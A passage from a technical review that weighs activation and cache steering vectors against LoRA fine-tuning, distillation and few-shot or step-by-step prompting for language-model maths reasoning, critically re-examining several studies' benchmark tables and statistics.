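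Fine-tuning, the missing baseline, might have been hard to beat. In *LightReasoner* (2025), LoRA training on correct solutions raised the GSM8K accuracy of a maths-specialised Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 42.5% to 69.2%. Cache steering raised accuracy on that benchmark by an average of 0.1 points. The two gains come from different models, and some of the 27-point gain from training may reflect better formatting rather than better reasoning. Training also lowered the model's score on SVAMP, another set of word problems, from 68.8% to 64.1%.

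Three studies compare steering with training on worked solutions, and each concludes that steering does about as well or better with far fewer resources. But most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and training clearly worked better for the smallest student models.

### A vector and LoRA from the same solutions

*CoT Vectors* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro. No larger model acts as teacher, so this is not distillation in the usual sense, but it shows how much a model can gain from the same text through a vector and through LoRA.

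Their case for a vector starts from attention. When a model gives its final answer after a chain of thought, each answer token attends to the question, to the chain of thought and to the earlier part of the answer. If $\mu$ is the share of attention that goes to the chain of thought, a head's output is

$$o_{\text{with}} = o_{\text{without}} + \mu\,(o_C - o_{\text{without}})$$

where $o_{\text{without}}$ is the output when the text contains no chain of thought, and $o_C$ is the output from attending to the chain of thought alone. Suppose one component of the output is 2 without the chain of thought and 6 from the chain of thought alone. If $\mu$ is 0.25, the component becomes 3, a shift of 1. The reasoning text thus affects a head just as an added vector would. The equation is exact, but the shift is different for every question and every token. That a single average vector can replace all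 these shifts is a hypothesis.

Wu and colleagues extracted a vector by running the model twice on each example, once with the question, solution and answer, and once with only the question and answer. They averaged the difference between the two runs' hidden states at the answer tokens over up to 3,000 examples (70 for MMLU-Pro). They then added this vector, at a strength of 1, to one layer's hidden state for every token the model generated.

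The trained vector comes from the same two runs. The run that includes the solution provides the target. In the other run, the researchers add a vector at one layer, and gradient descent adjusts that vector to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ measures how far the hidden states at the answer tokens are from those in the run with the solution. It is small when the vector reproduces the internal effect of the missing solution. The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Wu and colleagues call the two runs teacher and student, although both use the same frozen model.

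At test time, the model receives a step-by-step prompt and writes its own chain of thought with the vector added throughout. The vector was fitted to replace a chain of thought, but here it influences how the model writes one. The derivation gives no reason to expect this to help, so the case for it depends on the results, shown here as accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | Prompt only | Extracted vector | Trained vector | LoRA |
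|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH levels 1–3 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH levels 4–5 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.2 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | 56.4 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77.4 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH levels 1–3 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
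| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH levels 4–5 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 44.6 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average | 54.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 56.0 |

The trained vector has about 3,600 parameters for Qwen, compared with 10 million for LoRA. Averaged over four benchmarks, the vector scored 2.5 points higher than LoRA for Qwen and 0.2 points higher for Llama. Each benchmark score comes from 1,000 test questions, so the standard error is 1.2 to 1.6 points per benchmark and about 0.7 points for the average. For Llama, the differences between the two vectors and LoRA are too small to distinguish from sampling error. Qwen's 2.5-point gap looks more like a real difference, and nearly half of it comes from GSM8K.

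### Choosing the layer after seeing the scores

Wu and colleagues tried each kind of vector at every layer and reported the best layer for each benchmark. Choosing the best layer can show a gain even when the vectors have no real effect. Suppose adding a vector flips the result on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and each flip is as likely to help as to hurt. The net change then has a standard deviation of one point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, and the best of 28 independent results would be about two points above the baseline. The extracted vectors gained around one point for Llama on every benchmark, and around two points for Qwen on every benchmark except GSM8K. Averaged over all layers, they did worse than no vector.

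Accuracy depended heavily on which layers were steered. On GSM8K, the extracted vector for Qwen's layer 6 gave 78.2%, but the one for layer 14 gave 66.3%, eight points below the baseline. Vectors at layers 3, 7 and 15 together gave 80.1%, slightly better than LoRA, while vectors at layers 8 and 14 together gave 45.1%. The best layer changed from one benchmark to the next without a pattern, so a user would need labelled questions to find it.

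The problem seems to be the vectors taken from the middle layers rather than adding a vector at those layers. Adding the layer-6 vector at layer 14 gave 75.3% accuracy, but adding the layer-14 vector at layer 6 gave only 63.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the middle layers do the reasoning specific to each question, so their hidden states have no common direction that averaging could extract.

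The trained vectors look steadier. They usually worked best at or near the first layer and stayed close to the baseline or a little above it elsewhere. This is partly because the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of 50 for Qwen's layers after the first four, to avoid overfitting, and a vector that has hardly moved from its starting point can't hurt performance much. Still, the trained vector's best result, a gain of 8.9 points on GSM8K, is far larger than the noise, so a lucky choice of layer can't explain it.

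### Whether LoRA had a fair chance

Wu and colleagues tuned the training of the vectors separately for each model and dataset, using a grid search and manual adjustments, but used the same learning rate and rank (the number that sets the size of LoRA's matrices) for all LoRA training. Because LoRA's loss was very low from the start, they concluded that models which already write chains of thought have little left to learn from fine-tuning. The loss may instead have been low because the models already found these particular solutions easy to predict, perhaps from having seen similar ones in earlier training. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger teacher might have taught them more.

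The effect of training-set size also suggests that LoRA was poorly tuned. These are Qwen's scores on GSM8K, where the baseline is 74.6%:

| Training examples | Trained vector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| 500 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| 1,000 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| 3,000 | 83.5 | 79.0 |

The vector's lead over LoRA grew from 2.2 points with 100 examples to 4.5 with 3,000. One would expect the lead to shrink with more data, because LoRA has almost 2,800 times as many trainable parameters. Too low a learning rate for LoRA would explain the growing lead.

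The two methods also had different training losses. When Wu and colleagues trained the vector with the alignment loss alone, it scored 82.9% on GSM8K. With the prediction loss alone, it scored 78.4%, slightly below the 79.0% of LoRA, which they trained without the alignment loss. Most of the vector's lead on this benchmark therefore seems to come from the alignment loss, which they could also have used to train LoRA.

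Some of the gain may also come from steered models finishing more answers within the 512-token limit. In one published example, the unsteered model repeatedly counted bids at an auction without reaching an answer, while steering with either vector led to a correct solution. Finishing more answers is useful, but it is a smaller improvement than learning to reason. In another example, the unsteered model was right, and steering with either vector introduced mistakes.

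Sinii and colleagues report that steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning matched the accuracy of fully trained models and in several cases exceeded it.

### Long solutions from a stronger model

*Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the situation cache steering is meant for, because its solutions came from a stronger model. It used a public dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, an early reasoning model. The dataset contains ordinary short solutions and long ones that include planning, checking and backtracking. In mathematics, the long solutions averaged about 2,600 tokens and the short ones about 400.

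Their method, GLoRE, changes the student's hidden states in two ways. The first uses an extracted vector $p$, the average difference between the student's hidden state at the end of a long solution and at the end of an ordinary solution to the same problem. The researchers add it at a middle layer to the first token of the prompt and then restore the original length of the hidden state:

$$\tilde{h} = (h + \lambda p)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \lambda p \rVert}$$

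They set $\lambda$ to 0.1. This change affects later tokens only when they attend to the first token, so it works in much the same way as cache steering.

The second change depends on the question. For each example question, the researchers store the student's hidden state for the question and its hidden state after reading the ordinary solution. For a new question, they find the eight most similar stored questions, average the corresponding solution states, and add the average at the last token. This is closer to looking up relevant worked examples than to applying a fixed vector.

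The fine-tuned students learned from 100 long solutions in each of four subjects (mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology). The table gives the number of problems solved on each mathematics benchmark, calculated from the published percentages. The last column is the average of the three percentages.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | AMC 2023 (40 problems) | Average, % |
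|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step prompt | 364 | 4 | 19 | 44.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 374 | 7 | 24 | 52.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GLoRE | 381 | 8 | 24 | 54.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step prompt | 241 | 1 | 12 | 27.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 251 | 4 | 14 | 32.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GLoRE | 258 | 5 | 14 | 34.42 |

GLoRE and fine-tuning are most fairly described as tied, although Tang and colleagues write that GLoRE surpasses fine-tuning. With both Qwen and Llama, GLoRE solves eight more problems out of 570, seven from MATH and one from AIME. Because the three benchmarks count equally, the single AIME problem accounts for 1.1 points of GLoRE's 1.6-point lead in the average. Tang and colleagues also compared steering strengths, layers and numbers of retrieved examples on the MATH test questions themselves, which could easily have gained GLoRE a few problems.

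Without the retrieved states, the fixed vector solved 371 MATH problems with Qwen and 253 with Llama, compared with 374 and 251 after fine-tuning. This is also a tie, and it is more relevant to cache steering, which has no retrieval step.

However, the fine-tuning that GLoRE tied with was light. Tang and colleagues used only 400 solutions, compared with DeepSeek-AI's 800,000 samples, and don't report the learning rate or the number of training rounds. DeepSeek's distilled seven-billion-parameter Qwen scored about twice as high as GLoRE on AIME 2024, though its maths-specialised starting point probably accounts for some of that. But fine-tuning can make use of more solutions, whereas an average over solutions soon hardly changes as more are added.

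### Students with three billion parameters or fewer

The models in those two studies have seven or eight billion parameters. Ouyang, Lin and Kim tested smaller ones in *DenseSteer* (ICML 2026). They had noticed that the better Qwen models tend to solve problems in fewer steps, with more text in each. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the motivation was that long, fragmented explanations leave more chances for mistakes.

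Ouyang and colleagues were wary of using a teacher's solutions directly, because a small model assigns a low probability to text from a very different model. They had the student solve 50 GSM8K problems and asked GPT-5.1, a much stronger OpenAI model, to rewrite each solution in denser form without changing its reasoning. The steering vector is the average difference between the student's hidden states at the end of the rewritten and original solutions. A second version, InFamilySteer, uses solutions by a larger model from the same family instead of the rewrites. In both versions, they add the vector at one layer for every generated token.

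For comparison, they used the distillation recipes of Li, Yue and colleagues, with what they describe as over 2,000 teacher solutions. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with every question counted equally. The distillation column gives the accuracy of the best recipe for each student model.

| Student | Step-by-step prompt | Best distillation | DenseSteer | InFamilySteer |
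|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.0 | 31.7 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 46.9 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.2 | 61.3 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.5 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 53.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues emphasise the three-billion-parameter Qwen, where DenseSteer did best, but its lead there is only 1.2 points, or about 30 of some 2,560 questions. Neither approach made much difference at this size, so "competitive with distillation" is accurate but a weak claim. They also point to DenseSteer's 10% on AIME as a sign that steering helps most with hard problems. On a 30-problem exam, 10% is three correct answers, and the best distilled models got two.

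Distillation's advantage is much clearer for the two smallest students, whose results are in an appendix. Distillation raised their averages by 7.7 and 5.9 points, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 for DenseSteer. On MATH-500, distillation raised the one-billion-parameter Llama's score from 18.4% to 33.4%, while DenseSteer lowered it to 15.6%. Taking the best of several recipes slightly favors distillation, but the weaker recipe for this Llama still averaged 26.9%, more than either form of steering. The choice of benchmarks, if anything, favors steering, since the vectors came from GSM8K problems and about half of the test questions are from GSM8K.

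This is the best available evidence on students of the size cache steering was designed for, and it favours training. It also fits the view that steering draws out reasoning the student already has, because the weakest students would then gain least. Ouyang and colleagues likewise say in their limitations that DenseSteer can reorganise latent reasoning but can't reliably supply missing facts or skills.

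The control experiments test what the teacher contributes. All of them used the three-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, and the model scored 83.8% without steering in this run.

| Source of the positive examples | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's rewrites of the student's solutions | 85.9 |
| GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 84.7 |
| Random paraphrases | 84.6 |
| Merging steps by a fixed rule | 84.4 |
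| Compact solutions with wrong reasoning or answers | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.1's own solutions | 84.1 |

GPT-5.1's own solutions, the equivalent of GPT-4o's solutions in cache steering, were the least useful. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from correct, dense reasoning in the student's own style. The scores are too close to support that conclusion, since one standard error here is about one point and DenseSteer scored 84.8% in the main experiment and 85.9% in this one.

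The rewrites were not denser, either. Average density, which the researchers define as tokens per step, went from 38.8 in the original solutions to 38.4 in the rewrites. The average number of steps fell slightly, from 7.02 to 6.76, so whatever the vector captured came from a subtle contrast between the two sets.

The studies also disagree about where to steer. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results in the middle layers, where Wu and colleagues found that extracted vectors did harm. Anyone who uses a new student model or a new kind of vector probably has to search for the best layer again.

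### Steering during training

Steering and training can also work together. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered a model only while it was teaching, and the student ran without a steering vector.

They started from on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes its own solution to a problem. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that is also given a correct reference solution. At each point in the student's text, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student learns from text it wrote itself, this method avoids the mismatch that Yan and colleagues found in ordinary distillation.

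This training harmed models that already write long chains of thought. The teacher tended to refer to the reference solution, and the student learned to do the same. After training, 67% of the answers from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 mentioned an "example solution" or something similar that the student had not been given, compared with 14% before. The teacher also gave low probabilities to words like "wait" at points where the student should have checked its work.

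Chen and colleagues extracted one vector for citing a reference and another for reconsidering a step. They subtracted the first from the teacher's hidden states and added the second while the teacher was scoring the student's text. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary self-distillation | Random vector in the teacher | Steered teacher |
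|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 63.9 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 |

Students trained with the steered teacher scored 2.7 to 8.6 points higher than those trained with the ordinary teacher. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect, so the direction of the vectors mattered. Compared with the models before training, however, scores changed by only −0.6 to +1.7 points, and 1.7 points is six answers out of 360. Steering mostly repaired damage that the training had caused. The one larger gain came when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on problems where the teacher contributed new ideas, which raised its score to 64.2%.

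Adding the vectors directly to Qwen3-4B while it answered questions left its average accuracy almost unchanged, so they were nearly useless as a replacement for training, although they did help correct a training signal. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explores a related method that adds the steering vector to the student itself during LoRA training.

### The comparison that would settle the matter

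A decisive experiment would use the same teacher solutions and the same student for every method. The obvious choice is to fine-tune the six students from the cache steering study with LoRA on that study's GPT-4o solutions. The comparison should also include a steering vector trained on these solutions, to separate the effect of training from the effect of changing weights.

The fine-tuning baseline needs as much hyperparameter tuning as the steering vectors get. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), for example, tests LoRA at ranks of 1, 8, 64 and 256 alongside full fine-tuning. Settings should also be chosen on different problems from those used in the final test. *RealControlBench* (2026) extracts steering vectors from 160 MATH problems, chooses the layer and strength on another 60, and tests once on the remaining 280.

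But 280 questions are too few to detect small differences between the methods. If two methods disagree on 10% of questions, it takes about 4,000 questions for a one-point difference to reach two standard errors. The GSM8K and MATH test sets together have more than 6,000. The experiment should also vary the number of solutions, say from 100 to 10,000, because the better method may well depend on it. DenseSteer worked best with 25 to 50 pairs and did not improve with more, while distilled students seem to keep improving over a much wider range.

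*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes a similar comparison in image and video models. It fits steering vectors and a LoRA of the same size to the same samples, with the same number of updates. The two methods showed no clear difference in reproducing the gains from reinforcement learning on three models, and the vectors did better on a fourth. But when supervised fine-tuning had taught a model the face of a new, fictional person, vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more.

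If language models behave the same way, a vector should match LoRA on problems where GPT-4o's solutions only prompt the student to use what it already knows, and do worse than LoRA where the solutions contain something new to the student. Sorting the test questions by whether the untrained student ever solves them would test this directly. If a vector matched LoRA on the questions the student never solves, that would be strong evidence that steering can distill.

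## Steering compared with prompts

Cache steering is meant to give a student model the benefit of worked examples without putting them in the prompt. How well this can work depends partly on how much of their effect a single vector can capture.

### What a vector keeps of a worked example

Suppose a prompt contains a worked example $E$, and let $R$ stand for all the other text: the question, the formatting and the answer so far. When the model generates a token with query $q$, an attention head gives each position $i$ a raw weight $w_i = \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})$. Write $Z_E$ for the sum of these weights over the example and $Z_R$ for the sum over the rest. The head's output is

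$$o = \frac{\sum_{i\in E} w_i v_i + \sum_{i\in R} w_i v_i}{Z_E + Z_R}$$

Multiplying and dividing the first sum by $Z_E$ and the second by $Z_R$ gives

$$o = \mu\,o_E + (1-\mu)\,o_R, \qquad \mu = \frac{Z_E}{Z_E+Z_R}$$

Here $o_E$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the example, $o_R$ is what it would output without the example, and $\mu$ is the example's share of the total weight. The example therefore shifts the output by $o - o_R = \mu\,(o_E - o_R)$. Wu and colleagues start from the same split of the output, with a chain of thought in place of the example.

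Steering could add this shift at any one token, but the shift changes from token to token because $\mu$ and $o_E$ both depend on the query. The working in the tennis-ball example contains a multiplication (2 cans of 3 make 6) and an addition (5 + 6 = 11). Suppose the multiplication has the value (4, 0), the addition has the value (0, 4), and the rest of the text averages (1, 1). The table shows three tokens of a new answer.

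| What the token does | Raw weights: multiplication, addition, rest | $\mu$ | $o_E$ | Output | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a multiplication | 3, 1, 4 | 0.5 | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Starts an addition | 1, 3, 4 | 0.5 | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Copies a name from the question | 0.5, 0.5, 9 | 0.1 | (2, 2) | (1.1, 1.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

The average shift is about (0.37, 0.37). If activation steering adds this average at every token, it gives only a general push towards arithmetic. It pushes the first token equally towards addition and multiplication, and it shifts the third token nearly four times as much as the example did.

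Wu and colleagues replace $\mu$ with a constant of 1.0 in their extracted vectors. Cache steering keeps slightly more of the role of $\mu$, because an edited value has more effect on tokens that attend more strongly to its position. But that position is the last prompt token rather than an example, and every token that attends to it receives the same vector.

The split describes one head with fixed queries, keys and values. In a full model, the question comes after the examples, so its tokens already carry information from them, and $o_R$ changes too. This helps cache steering somewhat, since the last prompt token may hold a summary of the examples. But a summary averaged over hundreds of prompts can't supply a particular step when a problem requires it.

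An appendix to *RealControlBench* turns this into a condition for when a prompt must do at least as well as a vector added at one layer and one token. The prompt moves the hidden state at that point, which a vector can copy or improve on. It also changes the earlier keys and values that later layers read, which the vector can't do. If $D_k$ is what this second effect adds to the target score at layer $k$, no vector of the same length can beat the prompt when

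$$\sum_k D_k \;\geq\; \frac{B\,(H\sin\theta + MB)^2}{2H\cos\theta}$$

$B$ is the length of the prompt's shift at that point, $H$ is the slope of the score in the best permitted direction, $\theta$ (less than 90 degrees) is the angle between the two, and $M$ limits how fast the slope can change. With $B = 1$, $H = 2$, $M = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, the right-hand side is 0.25, so three later layers that contribute 0.1 each are enough to exceed it. The result is local and does not cover vectors added at every token or edits at every layer, so it does not settle the question for cache steering. The paper describes it as a mechanism, not a validated explanation of why prompts often work better than steering.

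Its experiments on simple instructions are consistent with this pattern, though. The researchers extracted vectors from 100 questions, each with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", and then steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 200 new questions without the instruction. The average-difference vector produced acceptable lowercase answers 80.5% to 89% of the time, not far below the instruction itself. For one-sentence answers, success ranged from 13% to 67%, compared with at least 86% for the instruction. When answers had to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every steering method scored 0% on every model, while the instruction worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers reported each vector at its best layer and strength on those same 200 questions, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the low scores.

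Writing in lowercase needs roughly the same adjustment at every token, while ending with a fixed sentence needs a different adjustment for each word, and only at the end. Step-by-step reasoning has features of both, because the model must show its work throughout but the content changes with each step. A steering vector should therefore probably match the effect of a bare instruction to reason more easily than the effect of worked examples that the student actually uses.

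### Cache steering and the step-by-step prompt

Belitsky and colleagues made only the easier comparison. They appended "Let's think step by step" to the questions and ran all six students on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. The differences in the table are in percentage points, averaged over the six students.

| Benchmark | Students for which steering beat the prompt | Steering minus prompt | Prompt minus plain question | Prompt and steering together, minus prompt |
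|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6 of 6 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3 of 6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| PIQA | 2 of 6 | −0.7 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K | 2 of 6 | −1.7 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| All four | 13 of 24 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +0.6 |

Steering and the prompt tie overall, and each improved on the plain question in 20 of the 24 cases. Belitsky and colleagues write that steering "often leads to performance gains" over the prompt, which is true on ARC-Challenge but only in about half the cases overall. Steering won all six cases on ARC-Challenge, but this is only moderately convincing evidence that it is better. If the two methods were equally good, steering would still win all six cases on a given benchmark once in 64 tries, and it had four benchmarks on which to do so.

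On GSM8K, the prompt's advantage comes mostly from two students. It beat steering by 6.9 points with the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 and by 4.4 with the three-billion-parameter Llama. With Phi-4-mini, steering beat the prompt by 3.8 points, mainly because the prompt lowered the model's accuracy. The best value strengths were also lowest on this benchmark, which suggests that stronger edits did harm. The student therefore gets little help from the vector on the one benchmark that requires several calculations in a row.

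The comparison also covers greedy decoding alone, as there are no results for the prompt with sampling.

Adding the vector to the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy above the prompt alone in 18 of 24 cases and left it unchanged in one. Excluding the tie, 18 or more wins in 23 would happen by chance about once in 200 tries, but the cases share students and questions, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The combination beat both the prompt alone and the vector alone in 12 cases. The vector thus seems to help these students in a way that the prompt does not, though the average benefit is 0.6 points and steered answers are also longer than prompted ones. The gains that Wu and colleagues report also come from adding a vector to a step-by-step prompt.

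With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the results differ sharply by benchmark (accuracy in per cent):

| Benchmark | Plain question | Step-by-step prompt | Cache steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 93.00 | 92.91 | 93.52 | 93.17 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.40 | 44.95 | 44.95 | 47.98 |
| MATH (subset) | 66.22 | 62.68 | 73.63 | 64.95 |

On GPQA Diamond, using the prompt and the vector together produced 95 correct answers, compared with 89 for either alone. On a test of this size, a difference of six questions could easily be due to chance.

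Steering's largest lead over prompting in the study, 11 points on MATH, is odd. About a third of it comes from the prompt lowering the model's score. With the vector and the prompt together, the model did slightly worse than with neither. If the vector had made the model better at mathematics, adding a one-phrase prompt should not undo that. The prompt might instead have changed how answers ended or made some of them run too long. Belitsky and colleagues describe how they graded GSM8K and the multiple-choice benchmarks but not MATH, so it is hard to rule out that grading affected the result.

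### A tuned vector against an untuned phrase

The tie may overstate how well steering compares with prompting, because Belitsky and colleagues tuned the vector separately for each student and benchmark but used one fixed phrase as the prompt in all 24 cases. They don't say which questions they used for tuning.

This could matter as much as the differences in the table. With the one-billion-parameter Llama on ARC-Challenge, the prompt's score of 53.75% falls within the range of steering's scores across its settings, so steering won but could have lost with a different setting. Treating the two methods equally would mean trying a dozen wordings of the instruction and keeping the best.

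*RealControlBench* has a cleaner comparison on MATH-500 because it keeps the tuning problems separate from the 280 test problems. It builds each pair from a correct solution by GPT-5.1 and the model's own solution. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Model | Plain question | Prompt | Average-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 228 | 222 | 235 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 136 | 146 | 129 |
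| Gemma-2-9B-it | 141 | 134 | 141 |
| All three (of 840) | 505 | 502 | 505 |

The vector and the prompt tied again, but here neither improved on the plain question. One of the other four methods steers along the direction that a trained classifier uses to distinguish the two kinds of solution. It solved 524 problems and scored 2.6 points higher than the prompt, but it was picked as the best of the five methods after the results were known.

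*Nudging Hidden States* (2026), a study of models that take spoken questions, reports more favorable results for steering. Steering beat chain-of-thought prompting in 11 of 12 combinations of model and steering method, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points depending on the method. Zhang and Viteri, working with text, also found that their vector did slightly better than a step-by-step prompt. Together, the studies suggest that a vector works about as well as a sentence of instruction and occasionally slightly better, which is a weak reason to start editing caches when that sentence takes only a few seconds to write.

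### Worked examples in the prompt

Belitsky and colleagues never put the worked examples in front of a test question. The positive prompts they used for extraction already end with an unanswered question, so replacing it with a test question would have produced a few-shot baseline. Without that baseline, readers can't tell whether the examples have a useful effect in a prompt, or how much of that effect the vector preserves.

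Two other studies do test few-shot prompts alongside steering, and they point in opposite directions.

Tang and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt usually lowered scores. With a step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 387 of 570 competition mathematics problems, and with a few-shot prompt it solved 368. On GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 61 to 53 correct answers out of 198. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 254 to 241 in mathematics and stayed at 40 on GPQA Diamond. BoostStep, which looks up a relevant example for each step of the solution, did slightly better in mathematics than the few-shot prompt but worse than the step-by-step prompt, solving 375 problems with Qwen and 250 with Llama. Their own method, which combines a fixed vector with states retrieved from similar solved questions, beat all of these prompts, though the few-shot prompt was a weak baseline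 for these models.

Tang and colleagues explain the result by saying that models lose the ability to learn from examples after supervised fine-tuning, and that a longer input distracts them from the problem. The first claim is too strong, since examples still helped some of the instruction-tuned models that Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested. Tang and colleagues cite only one source for it, a paper on fine-tuning a vision-language model. Distraction is more plausible, particularly for competition problems, where solving an example on a similar topic may take quite a different idea.

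Xie (2025) found the opposite in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*. One of the vectors in that study came from the same kind of contrast as cache steering's, which makes the study the closest thing to the test that cache steering lacks. To get this vector, Xie ran two Gemma 2 base models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on questions with and without worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the difference in hidden states. The second vector came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks hidden states down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Xie picked a single feature that was active mainly when the prompt contained examples.

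The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of both vectors with that of prompts on GSM8K alone and averaged over GSM8K and three easier sets of word problems (ASDIV, MAWPS and SVAMP). The last number in each output is taken as the answer.

| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, average | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 60.0 |
| Added instruction | 11.1 | 36.2 | 42.8 | 64.0 |
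| Average-difference vector | 12.1 | 38.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| First word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 15.1 | 38.2 | 53.9 | 64.4 |
| Single-feature vector | 16.8 | 44.7 | 49.1 | 68.4 |
| First word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 16.4 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 67.8 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.2 | 54.0 | 69.6 | 81.8 |

Prompting with eight worked examples gave higher accuracy than either steering vector on every benchmark with both models, usually by more than ten percentage points. On GSM8K, the average-difference vector achieved 30% of the gain from the examples with the small model and 66% with the large one. Over all four benchmarks, those figures dropped to 3% and 21% because the vector lowered accuracy on most of the easier sets. On SVAMP, for example, it lowered the large model's accuracy from 64.7% to 54.5%, while the eight examples raised it to 80.6%.

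Poor tuning can't explain why the single-feature vector lost. Xie compared several schedules for it, and the best scores in that comparison are the same as the final scores in the main results, so the vector already benefited from settings chosen on the reported scores.

The average-difference vector made the smaller model begin its answers with "If" and the larger one with "First". In the rows with a forced first word, adding that word to the end of the prompt gave an average accuracy within 0.1 points of steering with the vector. The single-feature vector had similar one-word equivalents. The last-layer vectors of Sinii and colleagues also worked mainly through the first word. Their vectors at the second-to-last layer left attention patterns largely unchanged and mainly raised the probability of words that describe a process and symbols that structure the text. Worked examples in a prompt,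 by contrast, give later tokens something to attend to throughout the answer.

The design of the single-feature vector made this outcome likely. At constant strength, it caused outputs such as "Since Since Since", so Xie reduced the strength after each token:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength falls from 400 at the first token ($t = 0$) to 2.4 at the tenth. A vector that fades this quickly can do little except determine how the answer begins. Cache steering leaves its edit in place for the whole answer, so it might keep more of the examples' effect than Xie's vectors did.

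### Why examples helped in one study and not the other

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the studies using different kinds of models. Tang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which write out their working by default. Xie used base models, which often don't, so the examples had to teach them both to show their steps and which steps to take. Xie left the instruction-tuned Gemma out of the reasoning experiments on the grounds that its fine-tuning already included chains of thought.

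Base models also have trouble ending their answers cleanly, and examples show them where to stop. In one of Xie's examples, a model correctly calculated that someone could make 12 purchases of 5 apples, but its sentence ended with "5 apples", so the grader took 5 as the answer. Accepting the right number anywhere in the output hardly changes the few-shot scores, but it reduces the larger model's gap between the average-difference vector and eight examples on GSM8K from 16 points to 11. So at most a third of that gap comes from how the answers end. With the smaller model, the more lenient count makes almost no difference.

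The problems differ too. Grade-school word problems are similar enough that eight solved examples can serve as patterns for the next, while AIME problems seldom share a pattern. The two studies also measure the benefit of examples against different baselines. Tang and colleagues used a step-by-step prompt, which already brings out most of the reasoning in an instruction-tuned model.

The six students in the cache steering study are instruction-tuned, like the models that examples did not help, but several are small and weak, like the models that benefited. In tests by Cheng, Pan and colleagues, examples improved the one-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics but not the three-billion-parameter one, and both are among the six students. A few-shot baseline could therefore be stronger than cache steering for some students and weaker for others.

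### The missing experiment

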